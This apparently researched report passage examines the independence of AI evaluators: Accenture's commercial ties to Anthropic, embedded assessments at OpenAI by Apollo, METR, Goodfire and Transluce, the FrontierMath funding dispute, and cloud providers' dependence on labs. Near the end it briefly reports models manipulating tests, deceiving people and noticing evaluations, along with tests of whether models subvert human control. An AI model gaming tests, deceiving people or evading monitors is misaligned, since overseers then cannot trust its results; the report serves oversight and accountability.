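Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still being worked out and said there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Some vagueness is reasonable in an arrangement this new. But the only later disclosure seems to be Anthropic's mention in October that Accenture was one of its evaluators, whereas METR published its redaction terms along with its findings in November.

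The rules on conflicting accounts could matter a lot. METR was free to criticise the gap between Anthropic's private and public statements about the pace of its research. Outsiders don't know whether Accenture's evaluators would be allowed to mention a similar discrepancy. Accenture does not appear to have published any findings about Anthropic, so its conduct as an evaluator can't be judged yet.

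### Accenture's business with Claude

The two companies were already partners. In an earlier collaboration with Amazon's cloud business, more than 1,400 Accenture engineers were to train as specialists in Anthropic's models. Under a much larger agreement in December 2025, about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would get Claude Code, a programming tool. Anthropic called this its largest deployment ever.

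Accenture also created a business group devoted to Anthropic, with its own teams and sales effort. The companies developed a product, built around Claude Code, that helps heads of technology measure and expand their programmers' use of AI. They planned other products for banks, healthcare companies and governments, and agreed to invest together in a centre inside Accenture to design more. Accenture described its side of the deal as an investment in "go-to-market muscle to drive Claude adoption at scale". On its website, Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform launched with Anthropic.

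The companies did not disclose the value of the December agreement. It runs for three years, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic and Accenture sign multi-year AI strategic partnership*, so it will expire around the end of 2028, a little over two years into the evaluation work. Accenture may therefore be negotiating to renew its sales partnership while its evaluators decide what to report about Anthropic.

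Work of this kind matters to Accenture partly because it is growing much faster than the rest of the firm. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Accenture expected its business with newer AI and data partners, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, to more than double. *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) noted that the firm's new bookings that spring were weaker than expected. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reported that by October, more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with Accenture within a year. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, named data and AI and the firm's technology partnerships among the main sources of growth.

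Accenture's shares rose 7% in after-hours trading when the companies announced the evaluation deal, according to Reuters. That is more than the evaluation work alone seems to justify. Accenture made a profit of $7.68bn in its 2025 financial year, according to AP's *Accenture* (2025). If its value rises in proportion to its profit, a 7% gain corresponds to about $540m of extra profit a year. Even if all of Anthropic's $1bn went to Accenture, the company would receive only $200m a year before costs. Investors may have expected closer commercial ties with Anthropic, or a new market in evaluating other labs. After-hours prices are volatile, though, and investors' hopes don't show how Accenture's evaluators will behave.

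### Why two tests of independence disagree

Accenture easily passes a test of fee dependence. Its quarterly results for the year to August 2026 add up to about $74bn in revenue. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Accenture Q4 FY2026* (2026) puts the last quarter at $18.68bn. Fees of $200m would be about 0.27% of the annual total. Anthropic would have to pay Accenture $7.4bn a year to reach 10%, the lower of the usual professional benchmarks.

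Andersen would have passed the same test with Enron, even though its Houston partners depended heavily on the account. Faculty may likewise depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture does. If Faculty earned $300m a year from its other work (an invented figure), another $200m from Anthropic would make up 40% of its income.

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bans auditors from providing certain other services to the companies they audit, however little the work adds to their revenue. By this standard Accenture looks much less independent, although the comparison isn't exact. Enron itself paid for Andersen's consulting, whereas most of Accenture's income from Claude presumably comes from other companies that want help using it.

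An SEC rule fits Accenture's position better. An auditor may not have a direct business relationship with a company it audits, except to provide professional services or to buy the company's products as an ordinary customer. Under such a rule, Accenture could probably use Claude Code but could hardly develop and market products with Anthropic. In a similar case, Ernst & Young audited the software maker PeopleSoft while installing PeopleSoft's software for other companies and marketing that service together with PeopleSoft. In 2004 an SEC administrative judge barred Ernst & Young from accepting new listed audit clients for six months because of this relationship, not because of errors in PeopleSoft's accounts.

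No law applies either test to AI evaluators. The two tests give different results for Accenture because fee dependence counts only what the lab itself pays, which is tiny compared with Accenture's large consulting business. The other test detects a conflict because that same business profits from Claude.

| Accenture's tie to Anthropic | Counts towards fee dependence? | Could Anthropic end it? | Could a damaging report hurt it even if Anthropic did nothing? |
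|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for evaluation | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Products developed with Anthropic | No, if other companies pay | Yes | Yes |
| Helping clients use Claude | No | Only partly | Yes |
| Accenture's own use of Claude Code | No, Accenture is the customer | Yes | Probably not |

Accenture's business relationship with Anthropic is a better test of its independence than its reliance on evaluation fees. Limits on fee dependence are meant for evaluators that cannot afford to lose a client, which Accenture clearly can. Its independence depends more on how much it would gain by keeping Anthropic happy, and evaluation fees are only part of that gain.

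As an invented example, suppose that over five years Accenture expects a profit of $150m from evaluating Anthropic and $750m from work involving Claude. A damaging report creates a 30% chance of losing the evaluation contract, an expected loss of $45m. It also creates a 10% chance that Anthropic favours another consultancy, which would cost Accenture a third of its Claude profits, an expected loss of $25m. Some clients also lose confidence in Claude, which lowers those profits by another 5%, or about $38m. The expected losses on Claude work total about $63m, more than the expected loss on the evaluation contract, even though Anthropic is unlikely to retaliate by favouring another consultancy.

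Accenture might lose less business when clients abandon Claude, because it could help them switch to another model. It had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Evidence that Claude was riskier than its competitors might therefore cost Accenture little, but evidence that no company's AI agents were ready for use in banks or hospitals would threaten far more of its business. Accenture's evaluators may be under more pressure to conclude that the risks of advanced AI are manageable than to defend Claude in particular.

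None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient. The research on auditors found no consistent link between consulting fees and poor audits, and most of Accenture's evaluators will probably never sell anything to a client. But the experiments on unconscious bias suggest that even weaker ties than Accenture has to Anthropic can affect a sincere judgement.

### The case for a large firm

Accenture can offer far more people than specialist evaluators such as METR, which had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff on its November study of Anthropic. A firm that spends $1bn on evaluation could keep a large team at Anthropic all year. A larger team is less likely to overlook the many failures that have nothing to do with bias, though it would not remove a bias.

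A large firm also has other work for its evaluators if a lab dismisses them, and it can afford lawyers if a lab disputes what the firm may publish. Anthropic adds that Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. This knowledge could help Accenture find problems that don't arise in a laboratory test, such as an agent that behaves well until it encounters a client's old, badly documented software.

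Accenture has a valuable reputation to protect, as DeAngelo's theory requires. But a careless evaluation might not damage that reputation, because most of Accenture's clients hire it to install and run technology, not for its opinions on AI safety. Accenture faces a greater risk if its clients are harmed. Suppose its evaluators knew of a serious flaw in Claude while its consultants were recommending Claude to banks and hospitals. If the flaw caused losses, those clients could sue as well as leave, so Accenture would have much more to lose than an evaluator with no such clients.

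The same situation creates a problem that a nonprofit like METR doesn't have. Evaluators usually have to keep a lab's secrets, so Accenture's might be unable to warn their colleagues, who would go on selling a product that the evaluators knew to be flawed. Large firms often keep such groups apart, but neither Accenture nor Anthropic appears to have explained how the evaluators will be separated from the Claude sales teams. Besides evaluating models, Faculty sells its own software and works with Accenture on projects for commercial clients, including clinical trials at the drug company Novartis.

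Accenture's commercial ties could make it better at finding faults. Its developers rely on Claude Code, and clients will blame Accenture if a project with Claude goes wrong, so it has reason to want Anthropic to fix problems early. But warning Anthropic privately is enough for that, and publishing the problems might reduce Accenture's sales. Accenture therefore has a stronger incentive to find problems than to report them publicly.

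Having several evaluators may help, just as competition from an investor-paid agency improved S&P's ratings. METR could have a similar effect on Accenture, because Anthropic cannot reward METR with consulting work, and Accenture would be embarrassed if METR found a serious problem that Accenture had missed or played down. This depends on both evaluators having access to the same systems and being free to publish what they find.

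### Anthropic's position on funding

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company would prefer evaluators to be paid from pooled or government sources, but is paying Accenture itself because neither source exists yet. A lab that waited for a better system would have no paid evaluators in the meantime. But a temporary arrangement backed by $2bn may be hard to replace once evaluators have built their businesses around it.

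Accenture meets Anthropic's condition that evaluators should not depend on it financially, if dependence means getting a large share of their revenue from Anthropic. It is less clear whether Accenture meets the condition of operational independence, because tens of thousands of its developers work with Anthropic's software, although they could presumably switch to a competitor's.

Pooled funding would stop Anthropic from using evaluation fees to influence Accenture, but Accenture would still profit from selling Claude. Only a rule barring evaluators from other significant business with the lab would address that conflict, and it might force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and the much larger business of helping companies use Anthropic's models.

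## Red-team contractors and small evaluation firms

Losing Anthropic's evaluation fees would barely affect Accenture, but much smaller organisations also test the labs' models. Apollo Research, for example, specialises in detecting models that secretly work against their developers. Only a handful of labs build models capable enough to need such a test, so Apollo could lose a large share of its work by offending one of them.

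### How a lab buys a test

Before releasing a model, a lab invites one or more evaluators, agrees terms with them, lends them the model for a limited time, receives their reports and usually summarises the results in the model's system card. The lab makes the main decisions at every stage, and an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to go along with them:

| Stage | What the lab controls | How the hope of another invitation can act |
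|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Whether to have an outside test, and who does it | The evaluator avoids seeming difficult |
| Contract | Fee, scope, confidentiality, right to publish | It accepts a narrow scope or a veto |
| Test window | Which version the evaluator gets, when, and for how long | It takes a rushed job rather than leave it to a competitor |
| Report to the lab | Who reads it, and how long the lab has to comment | It words a doubtful finding gently |
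| System card | Which findings to mention, and how | It doesn't contest a flattering summary |

A lab can stop inviting an evaluator. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access in the following months, according to AI Lab Watch, a blog about the labs' safety practices. Anthropic had said that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from Anthropic. A lab may therefore drop an evaluator for reasons unrelated to its findings. But an evaluator that hears nothing more can only guess whether its last report was the cause, and that uncertainty can make it cautious even if the lab never retaliates.

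Invitations had become more common by 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers. Because OpenAI has several testers to choose from, it doesn't need any one of them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as open-ended testing in which outside teams use their own methods. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, in money or in credits for its models, whatever they find, though some refuse payment on principle. It also requires them to keep information confidential and reviews what they want to publish.

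Outside evaluators sometimes get very little time to test a model. For its September 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could read the model's reasoning on only two. METR had complained about the limited time it got with two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. An evaluator could refuse such a job, but the lab might then release the model with no outside test. Accepting the job and publishing the limits of the testing is a reasonable compromise, although it lets the lab name an outside tester in its system card.

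OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the decision to OpenAI. An evaluator that can publish its own report can correct a selective summary, but otherwise the public gets only the lab's version. Nolan (2026) similarly argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, labs alone decide what the public learns about safety incidents.

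### Individual red-teamers

Labs also recruit individual experts. Between March and June 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers on GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and spoke a total of 45 languages. AI Lab Watch estimated that such a red-teamer typically spends about ten hours with a model, whereas a specialist organisation brings tests that took it about 10,000 hours to develop.

An expert with a full-time job elsewhere is unlikely to depend on the pay from red-teaming. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, ten hours would earn them $2,000. Access to an unreleased model and a place among its testers may matter more to them than the fee.

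Individual contractors, however, have much less power than firms. Each sees a small part of the testing and usually has no separate report to publish. When OpenAI set up a standing network of red-teamers in 2023, it offered to pay them but warned that projects would often involve confidentiality agreements.

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who tested GPT-4 before its release, thought OpenAI was doing too little to make the model safe. He later said that he went outside the usual channels to raise his concerns with a board member, and that OpenAI then dropped him from the programme because he had discussed the model with outsiders. This may not have been retaliation, since any company has to enforce confidentiality. But a tester in his position could appeal only to the staff who had recruited him.

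### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four: Apollo; METR; Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The other terms differ a good deal:

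| Assessor | What OpenAI provides | What else the assessor offers | Particular limits | Who the findings are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Access, tools and computing; any fee is unclear | Watcher, a monitoring product | Needs OpenAI's confirmation to use most staff conversations | The public, in two reports |
| Goodfire | Access; any fee is unclear | A platform for analysing models | No firm plan for a full public report | Mainly OpenAI's own researchers |
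| METR | Access, but no fee | Nothing for sale to labs | First assessment covers one training run | The public and OpenAI |
| Transluce | Computing, devices and workspace, but no fee | Docent, a tool for analysing AI agents | Cannot publish results on internal-only models | The public; an unredacted version for a board committee |

METR takes no fees from labs but relies on them for tokens and access. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets the priorities within it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

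Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, studying how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. The staff may ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

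The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. If that model behaves worse than those OpenAI already sells, the public report will omit the most important finding. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly, a right that would have helped Labenz. These arrangements are only as useful as the committee's response, since Enron's audit committee also heard about risky accounting and asked for no changes.

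OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be negotiating access for that assessment while it writes its report on the pilot. Although no money is involved, its position resembles that of an auditor whose contract is up for renewal.

Critics thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be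 enough* (2026).

### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions they will examine: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke models to do so, whether models do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice.

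If all six work full-time, the pilot will take two person-years, about four times as much work as METR's November study of Anthropic. At a hypothetical cost of $300,000 per researcher per year, that comes to $600,000. If OpenAI doesn't pay, Apollo needs donors or other customers to cover it. In 2024, Apollo was still looking for long-term donors who would each give at least $1m a year, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

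The publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are fairly protective. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three subjects, and can list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions and readers' ability to check them.

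This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, but unfavourable evidence will often be confidential too. In those cases, outsiders may find OpenAI's motives as hard to judge as Anthropic's were when Anthropic redacted METR's November assessment.

In a published report, Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may talk to the assessors. According to NPR, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

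OpenAI has some reason to insist on confirmation, because one engineer may be wrong about what another team is doing. But an employee with something damaging to report is likely to want privacy, and may stay silent if managers will hear about the conversation. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal doesn't help if the employee never tells Apollo the information.

Apollo calls its right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". The right lets Apollo warn readers about serious limits, and does little harm to OpenAI when the limits are mild. Apollo also has less incentive to stay quiet about poor access, because it can criticise the conditions without breaking its contract.

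Apollo Research has other ties to OpenAI. In its first years, it red-teamed an OpenAI service that lets customers retrain models, and advised an AI lab on the risk of models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Apollo and OpenAI later worked together on tests for such behaviour and an early method for reducing it, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Apollo may now have to judge training that its own research helped to shape. Financial auditors try to avoid reviewing their own work, but few other groups know as much about this kind of deception as Apollo does.

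### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

In early December, soon after the pilot began, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". For the first stage, OpenAI had promised access to selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said Meinke's statement mischaracterised the access OpenAI had initially intended to give. He added that the company was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

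Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that OpenAI had given less access than it announced, and too little for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to check. Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in late September, had warned that such evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions.

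This episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that Apollo is too dependent on OpenAI to criticise it. Apollo spoke out while it was still negotiating, when OpenAI could most easily have punished it. Apollo has some bargaining power, because OpenAI argues that outside assessments like this one make government-led oversight unnecessary. If Apollo left in protest, OpenAI would find that harder to argue.

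Still, Apollo Research was criticising its access, not one of OpenAI's models. The complaint may be entirely justified, but wider access would benefit Apollo as well as the public. Apollo has urged that outside assessments of training runs become a standard part of AI safety and has said it intends to provide them, so the complaint may also be good for its business.

The dispute also shows that OpenAI kept much of its control over the scope of the assessment, even after agreeing to publication terms that favoured Apollo. A rule against removing unfavourable findings does little if the assessors never see the evidence that would lead to them. Apollo could report that it could not answer a question, but readers would not learn whether the answer was reassuring or alarming.

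### Goodfire and the prospect of being bought

Goodfire's assessment looks the least like an outside check. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI. The work may be useful, and Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but fixing problems for a customer is a different role from reporting them to the public.

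OpenAI has also tried to buy Goodfire. Altman and other leaders spoke to the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* put the possible price at more than $5bn. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the companies discussed a partnership as an alternative, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Goodfire reportedly declined to sell because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

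The prospect of a sale to a lab can give a testing firm's owners a much stronger incentive to avoid damaging reports than fees do. Suppose a firm is worth $3bn on its own and a lab might pay $5bn for it. If a damaging report lowers the chance of a sale by five percentage points, the owners lose $100m on average. If the report is also certain to end a contract that earns $2m a year for five years, that loses them only another $10m. These figures are invented, but the gap is so large that even a remote chance of a sale could matter more than the contract.

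Ordinary conflict rules may not cover this incentive. Apollo Research, for example, excludes anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. An employee who owns 0.1% of a testing firm has no such interest in the lab, but would receive $5m if the lab bought the firm for $5bn. Limits on fee dependence would not cover it either, because a lab that might buy the firm need not be a customer.

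A firm that hopes to be acquired also has reason to do good work, because a lab that pays billions for expertise in finding faults will want evidence of that expertise. But the firm, like Accenture, can report its findings to the lab privately.

Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't desperate to please OpenAI, although it doesn't rule out a later sale at a higher price. Anthropic is also one of Goodfire's investors, so an unfavourable public report on OpenAI could help Anthropic but make OpenAI less likely to buy Goodfire. Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these interests is stronger, so readers have reason to ask for more of the evidence behind whatever Goodfire publishes.

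OpenAI has pursued other testing companies. In March 2026 it announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, whose software helps businesses red-team AI applications, including ones built on other labs' models. By October it was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes software vulnerabilities, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. A purchase makes an outside tester part of the lab, and competitors may no longer trust it with their secrets. It also lets a lab hire a testing firm's entire staff at once, rather than one at a time, as Enron did with dozens of accountants from Andersen, its auditor.

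OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually apply to individuals who change employers, so to cover acquisitions, a contract would also have to require the evaluation firm to disclose takeover talks or bar the lab from buying it for some time after an assessment.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a lab's money concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for the work. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with no more than 2% for earlier models. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper.

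In January 2025 the public also learned that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

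People who saw the 25% score in December couldn't take OpenAI's access into account, though the dispute didn't establish that OpenAI had cheated or that Epoch had made the test easier. Epoch withheld a set of problems from OpenAI to check whether models did worse on questions the company had never seen. This check protects the result even if nobody trusts a verbal promise.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The higher December figure may still have been accurate, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the model and the set of problems had also changed. Even so, Epoch published a much lower score for a customer's product only a few months after the dispute.

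Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. When choosing partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors don't subsidise companies. This makes sense for a nonprofit, but higher prices also give Epoch more reason to keep each contract.

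OpenAI remains a customer of Epoch AI, which lists two projects for it in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a system for checking solutions to a related set of unsolved problems. Epoch has also tested models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It gives the size of most of its large grants but not of these contracts, so outsiders can't calculate how much of its income comes from any lab.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies, arguing that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. One benchmark result is unlikely to move its diversified portfolio much, but Epoch measures AI progress and makes money when investors become more optimistic about AI. Epoch discloses the policy, which at least lets readers take it into account.

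### Do paid evaluators reach kinder conclusions?

No published study appears to compare the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators of AI models. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* did not test whether their findings differ, and the outside evaluations it covered dealt with so many different subjects that few can be compared closely.

Comparing METR's findings with a paid firm's would not establish whether payment affects the results, because the two examine different risks and often get different access. Labs also decide whom to invite, so a difference in findings could come from that choice rather than from payment. Studies of auditors' fees have the same problem. A fair comparison would need paid and unpaid teams to look for the same faults in the same model with equal access, but labs have little reason to arrange the same test twice.

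Evaluators' published criticism is the best available evidence of their independence, and some of it concerns the models themselves. METR reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour. Apollo Research found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved less often than earlier models, but warned that Argon's outputs often included remarks that it might be in a test, which made the result less convincing. In late 2024 Apollo published evidence that leading models, including OpenAI's o1, could deceive people. The findings didn't end its relationship with OpenAI, which did joint research with Apollo in 2025 and invited it in as an embedded assessor in 2026.

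These cases count against the idea that labs' contracts routinely silence evaluators. They are less informative about subtle bias, and the public never sees the reports that an evaluator softened or a lab kept private. Apollo's interests may also push it towards alarming conclusions, because donors and customers have more reason to pay a specialist in deceptive AI if models deceive people. Payment from a lab could push the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

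## Cloud providers whose revenue rests on a lab

A cloud provider is potentially the most powerful overseer of a lab because it can go beyond criticism and switch off the lab's computers. It also has far more money at stake than an evaluator does. Microsoft earned $24.1bn from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and owned about a quarter of the company, according to Microsoft's annual report.

### The case for using cloud providers

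*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper led by the researcher Lennart Heim, proposed that governments use cloud providers to help regulate AI. It gives them four jobs:

- protecting AI models and the computers that run them from theft and attack
- keeping records of who uses very large amounts of computing, so that governments can see what is being built
- verifying who customers are and what kind of work they are doing
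- enforcing rules by limiting or cutting off a customer's computing

Providers could do much of this without reading a lab's data. They already know how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and roughly how heavily it uses them. From this they can estimate how much computing a job has used and infer whether it is training a model or running a finished one.

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10^19 operations a second in total. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 29 days. An American executive order of 2023 required labs to report runs of that size to the government. A provider could make this calculation from its own records, but if the lab split the run evenly between two providers, each would see only half of it.

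A cloud provider can't tell from the size of a training run whether the model is dangerous. It would usually need an evaluator or a regulator to warn it that something was wrong, and its role would be to act on the warning.

Dependence on a lab matters more for some of these jobs than for others. A provider has a strong reason to protect a lab's models, because a theft would hurt both companies. Keeping records costs little if competitors have to do it too. Cutting off a large customer is much harder, because the provider loses income immediately and may never get the customer back.

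The United States began to adopt parts of the idea, then dropped most of them. Under President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, a 2024 bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train a powerful model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing quickly. The governor vetoed it, and the law California passed a year later put its safety duties on developers instead. A provider that overlooks a lab's dangerous behaviour therefore risks mainly its reputation.

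### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, the revenue it has under contract but hasn't yet earned. The rest had grown by 28% in a year, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the call with investors. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that the total backlog had just risen from $392bn to $625bn in one quarter. In October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250bn of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. OpenAI's 45% of the backlog was worth about $281bn.

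Later figures allow a rough update of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog. In July, Microsoft (2026) reported a backlog of $678bn, up from $368bn a year earlier, and told investors that, excluding OpenAI, it had grown by 25%. Even if none of the earlier total had come from OpenAI, other customers could account for only $460bn in June 2026, which leaves at least $218bn, or 32%, for OpenAI. If OpenAI's contracts were still worth $281bn, its share would be 41%. The true share is probably between the two, because all the growth in the latest quarter came from customers other than the leading labs. The total was almost unchanged at the end of September, at $677bn (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition*).

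OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue is smaller but rising. It was about 7% in the year to June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10bn in the next quarter, or about 11%. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox or from search and advertising. In its accounts to March, Microsoft still stated that no customer provided more than 10% of its revenue. OpenAI's share is now above the stricter of the two benchmarks that other professions use for fee dependence, but below the other, which is 15%.

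Parts of Microsoft depend on OpenAI much more than the whole company does, as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron more than the whole firm did. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) gives Azure's revenue for the same quarter as $33.2bn. OpenAI's $10bn would be 30% of that if it all went through Azure, but some of it is Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Corden's *“Around 70%” of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%. The managers of that business would presumably be the first to hear of a problem with OpenAI and have the most to lose by acting on it.

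The backlog is arguably the best of these measures, because a provider's incentive depends on the profits it still expects from a customer, and the backlog counts future income. Cloud providers also publish their backlog every quarter, whereas outsiders could only guess at most auditors' future fees. But the backlog measures revenue rather than profit, and a $250bn contract is worth that much only if the lab can pay.

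### Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave

The other large providers publish less about individual labs. The table uses the latest firm figures for each, some of which date from 2025:

| Provider and lab | Ownership | Provider's backlog | Lab's share of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Microsoft owns about 25% | $678bn (June 2026) | 32% to 41% (estimate) |
| Oracle and OpenAI | No known stake | $664bn (September 2026) | Up to 45% (estimate) |
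| Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon had invested $8bn by late 2024 | $244bn (end of 2025) | Not published |
| Google and Anthropic | Google owned about 14% in early 2025 | $240bn (end of 2025) | Not published |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | OpenAI received CoreWeave shares | $66.8bn (end of 2025) | Up to 34% (estimate) |

Oracle is more exposed to OpenAI than Microsoft is. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300bn of computing from Oracle over about five years. Spread evenly, that is $60bn a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57bn in its 2025 financial year. Insider Monkey's *Oracle (ORCL) Cloud Revenue Jumps 121% and its Backlog Hits $664 Billion* gives Oracle's total backlog. The 45% in the table is OpenAI's share of that backlog, assuming the whole contract is still in it.

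CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has always relied on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. During 2025 CoreWeave signed contracts worth up to $22.4bn with OpenAI, and under the first it agreed to issue OpenAI $350m of its shares. OpenAI therefore profits when CoreWeave does well, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement between a lab and its provider.

Amazon and Google depend on Anthropic partly as investors. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5bn on its Anthropic investment, compared with a total net profit of $21.2bn. Google's shares came without votes or a seat on Anthropic's board, according to court documents that The New York Times reported in March 2025. Google therefore benefits if Anthropic succeeds, but has few of the ways an ordinary shareholder has to influence the company's conduct.

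Microsoft has a stake in Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the Anthropic stake produced a $3.2bn gain in the quarter to June 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30bn of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic. If Microsoft acted against either lab, it would hurt one of its investments and perhaps help the other.

### What it would cost Microsoft to suspend OpenAI

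If Microsoft learned of a serious danger and suspended all of OpenAI's computing for 30 days, it would lose about $3.3bn of revenue, or 1% of its annual total, assuming OpenAI's computing brings in $10bn a quarter. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because OpenAI might still owe Microsoft a share of its revenue and other customers could use some of the idle chips.

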